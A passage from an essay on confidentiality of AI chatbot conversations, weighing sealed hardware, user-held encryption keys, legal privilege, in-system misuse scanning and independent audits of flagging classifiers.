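Sealed chatbots offer weaker privacy than encrypted messaging because users have to trust more parties, including the hardware manufacturer and whoever runs the abuse monitoring. Text can also leave the sealed system. The International Center for Law & Economics lists persistent memory, account history, outside tools and human safety review as ways the provider may regain access. If the bookkeeper asks a sealed chatbot to search the web for the penalty for backdating an invoice, the search company may receive her question.

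Barczentewicz also warns that a government could order the provider to make future chats readable. Attestation would make that hard to do secretly, since altered code has a different fingerprint. But the provider often writes the app that checks the fingerprint, so the order could cover the app too.

### Encrypting only the stored history

A provider can also let its systems read messages as they arrive and encrypt only the saved copies. The protection then depends on who has the key. If the provider holds it, encryption prevents a thief who steals the disks from reading the chats, but the provider can still decrypt them for a court. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that the company encrypts stored business data and lets customers control their own keys.

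If only the user holds the key, a provider that receives a demand for old chats can hand over only unreadable text. T3's *Just how private are your ChatGPT conversations?* explains that this was the attraction of Sam Altman's idea of encrypting temporary chats. The news organisations suing OpenAI would have had little use for 20 million logs encrypted this way. They or the police could still ask a court to make users decrypt their chats.

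The provider still receives new messages in readable form, so it can scan them, and a court could order it to start saving a suspect's messages. This option therefore protects past conversations much better than future ones. It is also the easiest to combine with today's monitoring, because scanning messages on arrival doesn't require a readable archive.

### Can code protect users better than courts?

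The International Center for Law & Economics argues that technical design may protect conversations sooner than a new privilege would. Legislators would have to decide what the privilege covers, who may claim it and when it can be overridden. Encryption needs no new legal doctrine, because a court generally can't make a provider produce conversations that the provider can't access.

The copyright case supports this argument. The people in the 20 million chats could not object to the disclosure, but encryption would have protected them anyway.

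But encryption gives users little protection in an ordinary lawsuit, where the other side can request the chats from them directly. If a husband in a divorce case has his chats on his phone, his wife's lawyer can demand them even if the chatbot's provider can't read them. A privilege would let him refuse. So the think tank is probably right about mass demands and warrants served on providers, but people in private disputes would still need a privilege to protect their chats.

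Encryption is also less selective than privilege, because it protects a recipe and a murder plan equally. If nobody but the user can decrypt the only copy of a chat, a judge can't carry out the private review that *Zolin* allows.

Technical and legal protections may reinforce each other. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks verifiable limits on access could support a user's claim to expect confidentiality. Barczentewicz thinks the technical protections won't last without legal ones, because a provider that tells a judge "we can't read it" may still be ordered to build a way to read it.

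### A provider that knows nothing

One objection to these chatbots is that a provider that can't read chats can't investigate misuse, warn a victim or answer for what its chatbot said. If OpenAI had been unable to read any ChatGPT conversations by June 2025, its staff would never have discussed calling the police about Van Rootselaar. The victims' families might never have learned what ChatGPT told her, unless a copy survived on her devices.

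A company might welcome being unable to read its users' conversations. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness by AI companies, but a company that makes conversations unreadable to itself can describe that as a privacy feature, and many of its users will want it.

By contrast, Anthropic initially required business customers using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The company's reason was that some cyberattacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests because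 that meant exposing its private questions.

Anthropic then announced a compromise in September 2026, under which the data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Automated monitoring sends warnings to the customer without Anthropic's staff needing to read anything, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Scanning inside the sealed system

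OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's equivalent, Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's related requests. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only the alert's category and severity. The customer can share the content with OpenAI, for example to appeal against a suspension. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting.

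This can work for a business because the alert can go to somebody responsible. A bank that learns of an attack from one of its accounts can find the employee. With a consumer account, the customer may be the person planning the violence, and a full alert would only tell her that her chat had been flagged. OpenAI would know only the chat's category, such as "violence", and its severity rating. It could close the account on that basis, but the police could do very little without knowing what she wrote. To allow useful warnings, a consumer version would have to release the text of the most serious chats, as Stuckey's plan for human reviewers implies.

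The DeepLearning.AI article rightly says that a promise that employees can't see data doesn't mean that the company's systems can't. This shouldn't matter much for the confidentiality of a chat that triggers no flag, because the software reads the chat without releasing or keeping any of it.

A flagged chat is different because a person reads it, and the provider then has a copy that can be obtained with a warrant. Prosecutors would receive only the flagged chats, but some of those could come from innocent defendants preparing to see a lawyer. The sealed system would protect those defendants no better than today's ChatGPT does, unless a use restriction stopped prosecutors from quoting the chats.

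Labels alone can also lead police to users. Police could ask the provider for every account with a severe flag for explosives, then seek warrants for the users' phones. If the Stored Communications Act applies, a user could argue that such a label is protected content because it reveals what the message was about. The safest course would be for the provider to delete labels soon after acting on them.

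### Who sets the threshold, and who checks it?

At present the company decides what to flag. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the specific criteria for its new scheme, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. This choice matters more in a sealed system, because the flagging threshold alone determines whether a person can read a chat. If a system that handles a billion chats releases one in 10,000, reviewers can read 100,000 of them. A software update that changed this to one in 1,000 would expose 900,000 more, without any change to the privacy policy. A legislature could reasonably define which categories of chat a system may release and cap the share released, leaving the technical settings to the company.

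Attestation can show that the approved code is running, but not that the code is good. Barczentewicz wants companies to disclose the technical details and allow outside audits. Publishing the whole classifier would help people evade it, so an auditor could instead examine it in confidence, measure how often it releases harmless chats and sign its fingerprint. Users' devices would then connect only to signed versions. As of August 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

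Software updates would make this difficult. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technology that keeps the provider from reading conversations can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges. If someone discovers a new kind of attack, the company can't wait a month for an auditor to sign the update. If it can run unsigned code in an emergency, users have to trust it to decide what counts as an emergency.

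An auditor also can't count the real attack plans that a classifier misses, because nobody reads the chats it doesn't flag. But after an attack, investigators may find the chats on the attacker's phone. If the provider has to archive every signed version of the classifier, investigators could run those chats through the version in use at the time to find out whether it failed to flag them or a reviewer saw the warning and did nothing.
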